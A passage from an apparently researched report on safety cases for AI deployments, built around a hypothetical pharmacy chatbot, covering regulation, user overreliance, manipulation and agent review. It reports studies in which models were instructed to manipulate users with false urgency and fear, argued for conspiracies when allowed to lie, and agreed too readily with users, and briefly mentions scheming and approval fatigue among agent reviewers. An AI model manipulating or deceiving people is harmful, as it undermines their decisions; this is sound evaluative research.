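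The EU AI Act's most detailed duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to take measures to use the system according to the provider's instructions (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*). The 2024 text also requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, report serious incidents, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

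These duties are close to the four claims, but deployers do not have to meet them yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments the EU published in July 2026, postponed the sections of the Act that contain both articles, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards, conformity assessment systems and official guidelines.

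A safety case written in late 2026 therefore cannot treat Article 26 as a reason to expect certain behaviour from operators. Even after the dates pass, the article will apply only to some operators. Cobalt's Annex III examples are recruitment, credit checks, education, law enforcement and border control, and a pharmacy assistant fits none of these. Article 26 also sets no maximum miss rate or reviewer workload, so an operator could comply and still fall short of what the safety case assumes.

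### What developers ask and what they publish

Developers can use contracts to set requirements for operators beyond those in law. OpenAI's main public account of its risk management, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), contains little about operators. It explains how the company meets Californian and EU rules on frontier models and assigns responsibility to two OpenAI companies, one for the United States and one for the EU, but it sets no duties for customers who build on the API.

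Some parts of the framework could cover operators. OpenAI documents why it accepts a model's remaining risk and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold, which could include an operator removing human review. OpenAI will also update its report on a model covered by the EU Act if changes in the model's use materially undermine the basis for accepting the risk, but it first has to learn of the change. Its listed sources of information about incidents are automated monitoring, employees, feedback from end users, regulators, the press and reviews of activity on and off its platform. An operator could file a support ticket, but the framework does not require it to.

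The division of responsibility predates the framework. According to ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, treats OpenAI's own safeguards as a baseline, so people who use another company's product built on the model also depend on that company's safeguards. On the same reading, the detailed allocation is in the API terms rather than the system card.

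These terms would establish what an operator had promised. To show how often operators keep their promises, a developer would have to publish how many it inspected, how it chose them, how many were in breach and how long each breach lasted. The framework does not include these figures, which a reader would need to repeat the calculation about lapses in review with real numbers.

### Whether a developer can answer for its operators

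A developer has good reasons to leave operators out of its safety case. It cannot see what happens at a pharmacy counter, it knows less about medicines than the chain does, and it may have thousands of customers. Bloomfield and Rushby place the analysis of hazards with the companies that build applications for the same reason. Vouching for operators might also encourage them to do less safety work themselves. In its guidance on AI scribes, NHS England tells organisations that they may remain liable for claims arising from a supplier's product, which gives them a reason to check it.

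Kasneci and Kasneci take the opposite position, that safety is a property of the whole "deployment stack" rather than of a model. Their perspective paper offers no new measurements, but the pharmacy calculation supports their position, since the model's error rate alone does not determine how many dangerous replies reach customers.

How much operators matter to a safety case depends on what its argument relies on. If a developer argues that its model is too weak to cause severe harm, operators matter mainly because they can add tools that make the model more capable, and testers can try those tools in advance. If the developer relies on filters that it runs itself, operators can do little to weaken them. If the argument relies on human review, the operator provides part of the safety, and the developer has to obtain evidence of that contribution or stop relying on it.

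The developer controls access, so it can make a claim about its own conduct without vouching for how an operator such as a pharmacy is run: *Only operators with a current safety case for their deployment can let the model act without our approval, and we withdraw that permission within seven days if their evidence lapses.* For all other operators, the developer should assume the worst case of no review, no logs and an audience open to anyone. If the risk is tolerable even then, the safety case needs no further claims about them.

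A claim that the developer will withdraw an operator's access when necessary also needs evidence. Withdrawing access costs the developer revenue and can leave the customers of, say, a pharmacy without answers, so the developer will be most tempted to delay with its largest operators. The best evidence would be a record of how often the developer has withdrawn permissions, how long it took, and whether it treated its largest operators the same way as others.

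## Claims about users' reliance on the model's answers

Even an operator that fully complies with its contract cannot control what customers do with the model's answers. Suppose the pharmacy chain opens a second service in which the app answers customers directly, without a pharmacist. If the app wrongly tells the father that his daughter's cough syrup is safe with her asthma medicine, the harm depends on whether he believes it and gives her the syrup. The module would therefore need a claim that covers both whether users believe the model's answers and whether they act on them.

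### Right and wrong answers, accepted and rejected

Overreliance is accepting a model's wrong output when the person could reasonably have discovered the error. Underreliance is rejecting a correct output. Reliance is appropriate when the person accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones.

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
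| Model is wrong | Overreliance, if the user could reasonably have found the error | Appropriate reliance |

If a father had no way of finding an error in the model's answer, he has not overrelied on it, but the error can still put his daughter at risk. A safety case should therefore count every error that users accept, whether or not they could have caught it.

All these terms describe what people do, and self-reported trust is a poor measure of that. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' own ratings of their reliance explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they agreed with the AI.

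The simplest measure is the overreliance rate:

overreliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers shown

This rate has a weakness that Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, set out to fix. A father who already thought the syrup was safe would have given it to his daughter anyway, so his agreement with the app does not show that the app influenced him. Schemmer and colleagues ask each person for an answer, show the AI's advice and then ask again. They count only cases in which the person or the AI was right at first, but not both, and calculate two ratios:

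relative AI reliance (RAIR) = times a person switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one ÷ times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = times a person kept a right answer against the AI's wrong one ÷ times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

A perfect user would score 100 per cent on both RAIR and RSR. Under this method, underreliance is 1 − RAIR and overreliance is 1 − RSR. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate overall if the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. A safety case needs a stricter test, because a team could pass this one and still accept too many dangerous errors.

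Researchers have not agreed on how to measure reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists several classifications that give the same behaviour different names. If a person and the AI are both wrong and the person then finds the right answer, this counts as appropriate reliance in one classification and "beneficial under-reliance" in another, while a third has no name for it. A module should therefore state the formula behind any reliance figure it reports.

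The choice of formula can change the figure a great deal. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer exam-style questions, first alone and then with CORA, an assistant that shows the sources behind its answers. CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, which Meta released in 2025. Over 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. In 48 decisions the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 31 of those 48, so the RSR was 64.6 per cent and overreliance was about 35 per cent.

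The 35 per cent figure measures how often CORA misled physicians who would otherwise have been right, so it leaves out the decisions in which both CORA and the physician were wrong at first. The published counts imply that there were 44 of these and that none ended in a right answer. CORA therefore gave 92 wrong answers, and a wrong final decision followed 61 of them, or 66 per cent. In some of the 44 decisions the physician may have kept a different wrong answer from CORA's, so physicians accepted between 18 and 66 per cent of CORA's errors.

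### The claim and its arithmetic

For the pharmacy's direct service, the claim would have this form:

harmful errors acted on = model error rate × acceptance rate when wrong × share acted on

The model error rate is the share of answers that contain a harmful error. The acceptance rate is the share of these harmful errors that customers believe. The share acted on is the proportion of believed errors that lead a customer to take, give or stop a medicine. As in the calculation for the pharmacists, all the factors must refer to the same answers and the same people.

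Suppose 2 per cent of the app's answers contain a harmful error and customers accept 60 per cent of these. Customers then accept a harmful error in 1.2 per cent of answers. The developer releases a model that makes half as many harmful errors, but customers become less careful, like the pharmacists who began to skim, and accept 90 per cent of the errors that remain. They now accept a harmful error in 0.9 per cent of answers, so halving the model's errors has cut accepted errors by only a quarter.

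The third factor, the share of accepted errors that customers act on, can cancel even that gain. If customers act on half of the errors they accept, 0.6 per cent of the old model's answers lead to harmful action. With the new model, customers may also stop phoning the pharmacy to check. If they then act on 70 per cent of the errors they accept, 0.63 per cent of answers lead to harmful action, slightly more than before the upgrade.

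Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence or one's own judgement points the other way. Chanda and colleagues note that it would show up as a high RAIR with an RSR close to zero. The physicians in their study did not show that pattern.

The rise in acceptance from 60 to 90 per cent is invented, but there are reasons to expect some rise. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that errors become harder to detect as models improve, because the output looks more convincing. Kasneci and Kasneci describe a "calibration debt", a gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. The gap grows because satisfactory answers build a habit of relying on the system, and severe failures may be too rare to break that habit.

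Neither paper measures such a rise. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote a position paper without a user study, and they acknowledge that the known cases of harm from overreliance on language models are often isolated. They also had three language models label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, and found that overreliance made up a sustained share of incidents over the past decade. But incident reports cannot supply an acceptance rate, because nobody reports the wrong answers that users caught. The chain would have to measure acceptance itself, and do so again after customers had used the app for several months.

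### Members of the public with a chatbot

A trial at Oxford suggests that, for the general public, the work cannot be divided as the formula seems to allow, with the model team supplying the error rate and a study of users supplying the rest. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a chatbot based on a different 2024 model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search.

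When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, but the groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action.

Much of the loss occurred before participants had to accept or reject anything. The table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition.

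| Model | Given the whole scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Llama 3 missed every relevant condition in 0.8 per cent of its tests and in 33 per cent of its conversations. Command R+ had the worst score in the tests and the best in conversation, although the margins of error in conversation overlap. The transcripts partly explain the gap between tests and conversations. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only some of the information, and in nine of those 16 the participant never mentioned further symptoms.

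Participants were then only slightly better than chance at picking the correct conditions from the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions at the end, of which 38.7 per cent were correct.

Tests without human participants predicted these results poorly. Models sometimes scored above 80 per cent on medical exam questions about conditions for which the people using them scored below 20 per cent in the study. Simulated patients, played by a language model, did better than the real participants, and their results correlated only weakly with the participants' results.

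For a service open to the public, the module therefore has to include its own measurement of the error rate in conversations with real users. The participants read about symptoms rather than feeling them, and a person with a real headache might describe it better, or worse if frightened. Newer models might also ask better questions, but the evidence for this is weak. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), five newer open-weight models received prompts that left out what the question referred to. They asked for clarification on 33.7 per cent and answered the rest.

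### When a wrong answer comes with a source

Acceptance also depends on how convincing a wrong answer looks. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians to judge whether CORA's sources supported its answer, separately from whether they thought it was right. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions where no source seemed to support CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. When CORA was right, physicians who had been wrong adopted its advice in 76.9 per cent of decisions with apparent support and 34.0 per cent of those without.

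The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so the causation could be reversed. A physician already persuaded by a wrong answer may read its source generously. But the study also asked physicians to assess the sources for every answer, an advantage they would often lack at work.

A single acceptance rate would hide how much users' reliance depends on whether an error seems well sourced. Among physicians whose initial answer was correct, 8 per cent abandoned it for an unsupported error and 65 per cent for one that seemed well sourced. If the pharmacy app began to cite sources, its old acceptance rate would no longer apply, even if the citations also made the model more accurate. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "legitimacy laundering" for documents that lend authority to a conclusion they do not justify. They recommend showing users the exact supporting passage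 and marking what the model inferred, but they report no measured effect of these changes.

### Answers that nobody can mark

Unlike exam questions, much of what people ask a chatbot has no single right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that an answer can be right in most of its sentences and wrong in one, and that a user can adopt its reasoning while rejecting its recommendation. A user's opinion may also form over twenty messages, without a single moment when the user accepts the model's view. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the model's text survives in the user's final version, how the model's influence builds up over a conversation and whether users check sources.

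When a question has no correct answer, Ibrahim and colleagues would judge reliance by its outcome, so a person who relies on the model and does not achieve their goal has overrelied. This definition is too broad for a safety case because it would count a customer who follows sound advice and gets worse anyway as overreliant. Outcomes are useful evidence only if the study also follows similar people who did not use the model. The pharmacy can avoid most of this problem by limiting its claim to questions whose answers a pharmacist could mark right or wrong, but the developer of a general chat service cannot.

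Some signs of overreliance can be observed without knowing whether the model's answers are correct. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study by Liu and colleagues, who recorded 77 people solving quizzes, summarising articles and planning trips with a model into which they had injected plausible misinformation. People who overrelied heavily tended to copy whole paragraphs, skip reading the task at the start and go back to the model repeatedly. Some hesitated over a false statement and accepted it anyway. A chat service could count some of these habits in its logs, though it would first need to check that they predict accepted errors among its own users.

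### Emotional dependence and lost skills

Reliance can harm people even when every answer is correct. Someone may become emotionally dependent on the chatbot or lose a skill through lack of practice. The three-factor product does not include either harm, so the module would need separate claims about them.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, who asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation. After adjustment for starting scores, people who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and had less contact with other people.

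The trial does not establish that longer use caused these differences, because participants chose how long to talk. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so changes over the four weeks may have other causes, such as holidays. Most participants used the chatbot lightly. The average was 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, although the heaviest user averaged almost 28.

In a companion study of ordinary use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, so a claim about the average user would miss them. In the trial, the average dependence score after one week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, which would look reassuring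 in a safety case. A better claim would limit the share of users who score above a stated level, with a separate limit for the tenth of users who use the model most.

The claim that reliance erodes users' skills rests more on argument than on measurement. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, a mistake about a particular answer, from overdependence, a habit of handing over tasks one could do oneself. They accept that it matters little if calculators have made people slower at mental arithmetic, because calculators are highly reliable and the skill is narrow. Language models are less reliable, and people use them for reasoning, writing and judgement, which are the skills needed to spot a model's mistakes. If this is right, the acceptance rate could rise over the years even with the same model. Their paper gives no rate of skill loss that a safety case could use.

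### Explanations, expressions of doubt and friction

Explanations are the remedy researchers have most often proposed for overreliance, but results have been mixed. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a simple text classifier. Half of the participants also saw which words had influenced the classifier. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares explanations that include examples with other kinds of explanation and with no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tests explanations in ordinary sentences.

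| Study | Explanation | Following right advice | Resisting wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | Highlighted words | RAIR rose from 29.6% to 38.9% | RSR was 71.9% without and 69.5% with, a difference that could be chance |
| *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* | Examples | RAIR was 0.3–32.9% higher than with feature-based explanations | RSR was 1.0–24.6% lower than with no explanation |
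| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Ordinary sentences | Appropriate reliance overall rose by 2.1 and 3.8 points in two comparisons | People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without and 37.7% with, a difference that could be chance |

Explanations did not help people resist wrong advice in any of the three experiments, and examples made them worse at it. Explanations can reduce underreliance, which is useful where people ignore a good model, but these results don't justify assuming in a safety case that explanations will make users accept fewer errors. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in people's decisions when AI help came with explanations.

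A model could instead tell users when it is unsure, but this helps only if it expresses doubt mainly when it is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, two raters scored 5,620 responses from the five models. Of the wrong answers, 75.3 per cent contained no expression of doubt. Expressions of doubt separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.56. This means that a reader given one right and one wrong answer, who trusted the less hedged one, would choose correctly about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

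Users also have to notice when a model disagrees with them. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested this by showing English, German and Chinese speakers a model's responses to false statements and asking how accurate the statements were. The responses included indirect disagreement and disagreement mixed with agreement, and most forms did not reliably convey that a statement was false. If the father assumes that the syrup is safe and asks only how much to give, an answer that opens with a dose and mentions the asthma medicine in its fourth sentence might not correct him. A test that scored only the text could still mark that answer as right.

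Friction slows the user down, for example by requiring them to give their own answer before they see the model's. According to *Does More Advice Help?*, such steps can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. The number of additional right answers users reject for each wrong answer they avoid depends on how rare errors are. Suppose the app gives 10,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and customers accept 60 per cent of the wrong answers and 95 per cent of the right ones. With an added step, they accept 45 and 90 per cent. Customers then accept 30 fewer wrong answers and reject 490 more right ones, about 16 for each error avoided.

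The chain could do better by adding the step only where errors are concentrated. If questions about children's doses made up a tenth of the total but half of the wrong answers, adding the step to those questions alone would prevent customers from accepting 15 wrong answers and lead them to reject 45 right ones, or three for each error avoided. Kasneci and Kasneci likewise reserve such steps for high-impact actions, and suggest that people also write a justification in their own words. Whether avoiding one error justifies rejecting three right answers depends on what customers do instead. Phoning a pharmacist takes a few minutes, but leaving a child's asthma untreated could do more harm than following the wrong answer.

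The before-and-after method itself adds friction, because it makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Customers of a real app do not do this, so RSR figures from such experiments may overstate how well customers would resist wrong answers.

### What developers have measured

OpenAI's work on emotional use shows that a developer can study reliance on its own platform at a large scale, using classifiers instead of human readers. But emotional dependence is not one of the factors being multiplied. In a similar way, a developer could estimate how often users accept wrong answers by having experts mark a sample of answers and then examining what users wrote next. At an error rate of 1 per cent, experts would have to mark about 30,000 answers to find 300 wrong ones, and many users would write nothing after a wrong answer.

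Developers routinely test their models for errors, but the Oxford trial shows that tests without users can understate the error rate many times over. The acceptance figures from Schemmer and colleagues, Bean and colleagues, and Chanda and colleagues come from researchers at universities and a cancer research centre, not from frontier developers. Developers have since replaced the language models used in the two medical studies.

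None of those three studies measured the share of accepted errors that people act on. Their participants judged hotel reviews or answered questions about written cases or imagined symptoms, so nobody took a medicine because of what a model had told them. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes days or weeks later where advice takes time to have consequences, and the pharmacy could ask customers what they did. Until it has asked them, it should assume that customers act on every error they accept. In the worked example, it could then claim that customers act on a harmful error in at most 0.9 per cent of answers, provided it had measured the 90 per cent acceptance rate. Without that measurement, it would also have to assume that customers accept every error, and its limit would be the model's error rate in conversation with them.

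## Claims about the model's influence on what users believe and do

The app can harm a customer by pressuring her, as well as by giving her a wrong answer that she fails to check. For example, the pharmacy chain might instruct its direct service to recommend the chain's own iron tablets to anyone who asks about tiredness. The app tells a customer that tiredness can be the first sign of something serious, that most people her age take a supplement and that the offer ends tonight. She could check the ingredients and the price and still buy something she does not need. A claim about reliance would not cover this, so the module also needs a claim about the model's influence.

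### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., Google DeepMind, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence meant to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion gives the person facts and reasons to weigh. Manipulation deliberately bypasses the person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is the form of manipulation that deliberately creates a false belief.

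An app that says iron tablets help people who lack iron is using rational persuasion, even if this sells more packs. Inventing a deadline for buying them is manipulation. Overreliance can follow from an accidental error, whereas manipulation itself makes users less likely to check properly.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm occurs whenever a model tries to manipulate someone, because the attempt undermines the person's ability to decide for themselves. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. A safety case should limit both, since a tactic that fails on most customers may work on a frightened one.

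### A claim with two limits

For the pharmacy, the claim might read:

*Between 1 March and 31 August, at most 1 in 1,000 of the app's replies uses a listed manipulative tactic, and such tactics raise the share of customers who buy a recommended product by no more than 1 percentage point.*

To test the first limit, trained raters or a classifier would check a sample of replies against a written list of tactics. Testing the second limit requires a control group, because some customers would have bought the tablets anyway. The chain could also measure changes in belief by asking customers to rate their need for a supplement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, then subtracting the change in the control group.

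An ordinary control group measures only the app's total influence, including the legitimate part. To isolate the manipulative part, the chain would need a third group of customers, who see the app's replies after an editor has removed any manipulative tactics. Suppose 6 per cent of customers buy the tablets after reading a neutral leaflet, 8 per cent after talking to the edited app and 9 per cent after talking to the real one. The app's total influence is 3 percentage points, of which 1 point comes from the tactics. Measuring that 1 point to within a point either way would take about 6,000 customers in each of the two app groups. Without the edited version, the cautious course is to count all 3 points as manipulation.

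This claim is a proposal. Published experiments measure its parts, but none of those described below compares a model with an edited version of itself.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two health supplements. A third then read cards that favoured one option. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. The researchers told the model not to deceive one group of these participants, and to use manipulative tactics on the other. Participants could then commit part of a small bonus to their choice, for example by donating to a campaign group. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were invented.

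The table gives the share of initially opposed participants who changed sides, and the share of all participants who committed money.

| | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides: policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides: finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides: health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money: policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money: finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
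| Committed money: health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The effect on beliefs was much larger than the effect on money, and the difference in money was statistically significant only in finance. A module that measured only opinions could therefore overstate the effect on behaviour. But the cards were also one-sided, so the table understates the model's influence relative to a neutral leaflet.

The health results would give the pharmacy little reassurance. The researchers suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics made it repetitive and less engaging, and participants did rate it as less knowledgeable on those topics. An operator whose instructions loosened those safeguards might get results closer to those in finance. Results in India also differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so the claim would have to name the countries it covers.

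The studies covered eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform. In the policy studies, 30.3 per cent of replies contained at least one tactic when the model was instructed to manipulate, and 8.8 per cent when it had only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions changed beliefs and behaviour by similar amounts in most comparisons. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in participants' views, and attacks on an out-group with more. The module therefore has to measure tactics and influence separately, because a low count of tactics is not evidence of low influence.

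Counting tactics is also unreliable. The language model that did the counting labelled 94.8 per cent of clear examples correctly but only 57.3 per cent of hard ones. On a small set of hard examples, experts and lay raters agreed no better than chance. In simulated conversations where the model's only instruction was to help someone decide, tactics were still flagged in 1.9 per cent of replies, 19 times the pharmacy chain's limit. Some of those may be false alarms, but the chain would need a better test to know how many.

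### Debaters, canvassers and the number of claims

Professional persuaders are another baseline. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Their agreement with a policy, on a 100-point scale, rose about 14 points more after talking to an AI than after a chat about something unrelated. The corresponding gain was 8.3 points after talking to elite debaters, including four world champions, and 6.9 after talking to professional canvassers.

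The fourth experiment also found an effect on what participants did. They could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase achieved by canvassers from a fundraising firm. The sums were small, and the model had instructions to use facts about what donations achieve.

Much of the AI models' advantage over debaters seems to come from the volume of text they write. The models wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to human length and speed, the models' lead over debaters who had practised against them disappeared. Checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. An operator could therefore cap the length and speed of replies, although this might also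 remove useful information.

The definition of manipulation is hard to apply when a model makes many claims quickly. A long series of true statements uses none of the eight tactics, and a person could weigh each one, but most people cannot check 37 claims in 15 minutes. Participants also showed little sign of noticing false claims, since the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to their sense that the other side had made things up. The module could address this by limiting the share of false claims as well as the share of replies that use the tactics.

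False arguments do not seem to be much less persuasive than true ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Participants rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative than the one that debunked it.

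The same experiments support two controls. Telling the model to give only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to make that case. However, refusal varies between developers. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any such request. The module should therefore take refusal rates from tests of the model it covers.

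### How large a shift is too large

None of these experiments shows how much influence is acceptable. Google has come closest to setting a limit. In September 2025, it added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result. Google then requires a safety case before external release. But the company calls the level exploratory and gives no number for "substantially", so it is unclear whether a rise from 35 to 62 per cent in the share of people who change their investment would count.

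The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models requires more precision. Developers must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes this rule and lists the threats that twelve companies' policies covered in December 2025. Only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's policies included manipulation.

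OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as a systemic risk. The framework sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but no measurable tier for manipulation. The document is a public summary, so the full version may contain one. OpenAI's example of severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, fits manipulation badly because small shifts in many people's opinions rarely add up to one incident.

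OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for influence campaigns, whose effect depends on who runs them and whom they reach. As an example of what monitoring can find, a study by Anthropic and the University of Toronto used an automated classifier to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, according to an Ars Technica report reposted by SoylentNews. The classifier found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, most often because the model agreed too readily with the user. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would have about 770 such conversations daily. But the classifier measured potential rather than actual harm, since a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do.

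### One conversation and many months

A limit on influence also needs a time span. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in their first three experiments for their views again five to ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

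This fading is reassuring if a person has one such conversation, but many people talk to a chatbot every week. Suppose a person has one persuasive conversation a month, and the effect fades by the same percentage each month, leaving 1.9 of 12.9 points after ten months. If each conversation only restores the original effect, the shift never exceeds 12.9 points. If each adds another 12.9 points, the shift levels off at about 74 points. That is implausibly high, because there is a limit to how far a person's views can move, but the follow-up cannot show where in this range the actual shift would fall.

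Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested longer exposure. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to an ordinary chatbot, to one that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, or to an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views are spread), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts amount to 1 and 21 percentage points.

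Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force anyone into a political argument. This is the strongest evidence so far for general chat, although a shift of 1 percentage point among ten million users would still be 100,000 people. It applies poorly to the pharmacy because, while most people seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy, every customer who opens the app has already raised the subject the chain wants to influence them on.

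A study for the pharmacy would have to randomise customers rather than conversations and keep a control group for the whole period. It should record how often the app recommends a product, to distinguish weak persuasion from rare exposure. It should also count purchases and refunds, and check again some months after customers stop using the app. Such a study has to be large. At the usual statistical standards, a trial with about 120 people per group can detect a shift of 0.36 standard deviations, but detecting a shift of 0.034 takes about 13,600 per group. Asking people for their views beforehand considerably reduces the number needed.

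Time is the harder constraint. A study with eight weeks of use and a six-month follow-up would outlast the pharmacy's claim, which runs from March to August, and the developer may replace the model before the results arrive. The chain could give each new version to a random half of its customers first and compare their purchases with those of the other half. This would detect a sudden increase in influence within weeks, while the longer study tests whether small effects accumulate.

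## Claims about people who review an agent's work

Customers of the pharmacy's app can ignore a bad answer. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by running commands, editing files or sending messages, so it can do damage before any customer notices. A safety case for an agent may therefore depend on the people who review its work. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Google DeepMind's case on scheming depended on such reviewers but didn't specify who they were.

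Suppose the pharmacy chain uses an agent to maintain the software behind its medicines database. A programmer approves the agent's commands before they run. A colleague reads the finished change before it goes live. An engineer on call answers alerts from a monitor, an automated system that tracks what the agent does. The module needs a separate claim for each of these jobs, because the same mistake has different consequences in each.

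| Job | A miss | A false alarm | The delay that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | Approving a harmful command | Refusing a harmless one | The agent waits, so a slow reviewer costs time rather than safety |
| Reviewing finished work | Accepting a faulty change | Sending back a sound one | From finding a fault in live software to removing it |
| Answering an alert | Dismissing a real alert | Stopping harmless activity | From the harmful action to the moment the agent stops |

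Each claim should include a miss rate, a false alarm rate, the time taken to stop an action and the number of items each reviewer handles per day, because a reviewer can improve any one of these by doing worse on others. A reviewer who refuses everything has a miss rate of zero, and one who reads ten requests a day may catch faults that she would miss if she read two hundred.

### Approving actions one at a time

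If the agent asks for permission 200 times a day and the programmer can spare 20 minutes, she has six seconds for each request. People in that position start to approve out of habit, which is called approval fatigue. The chain could let the agent do low-risk things, such as reading files, without asking. If that left ten requests a day, she would have two minutes for each.

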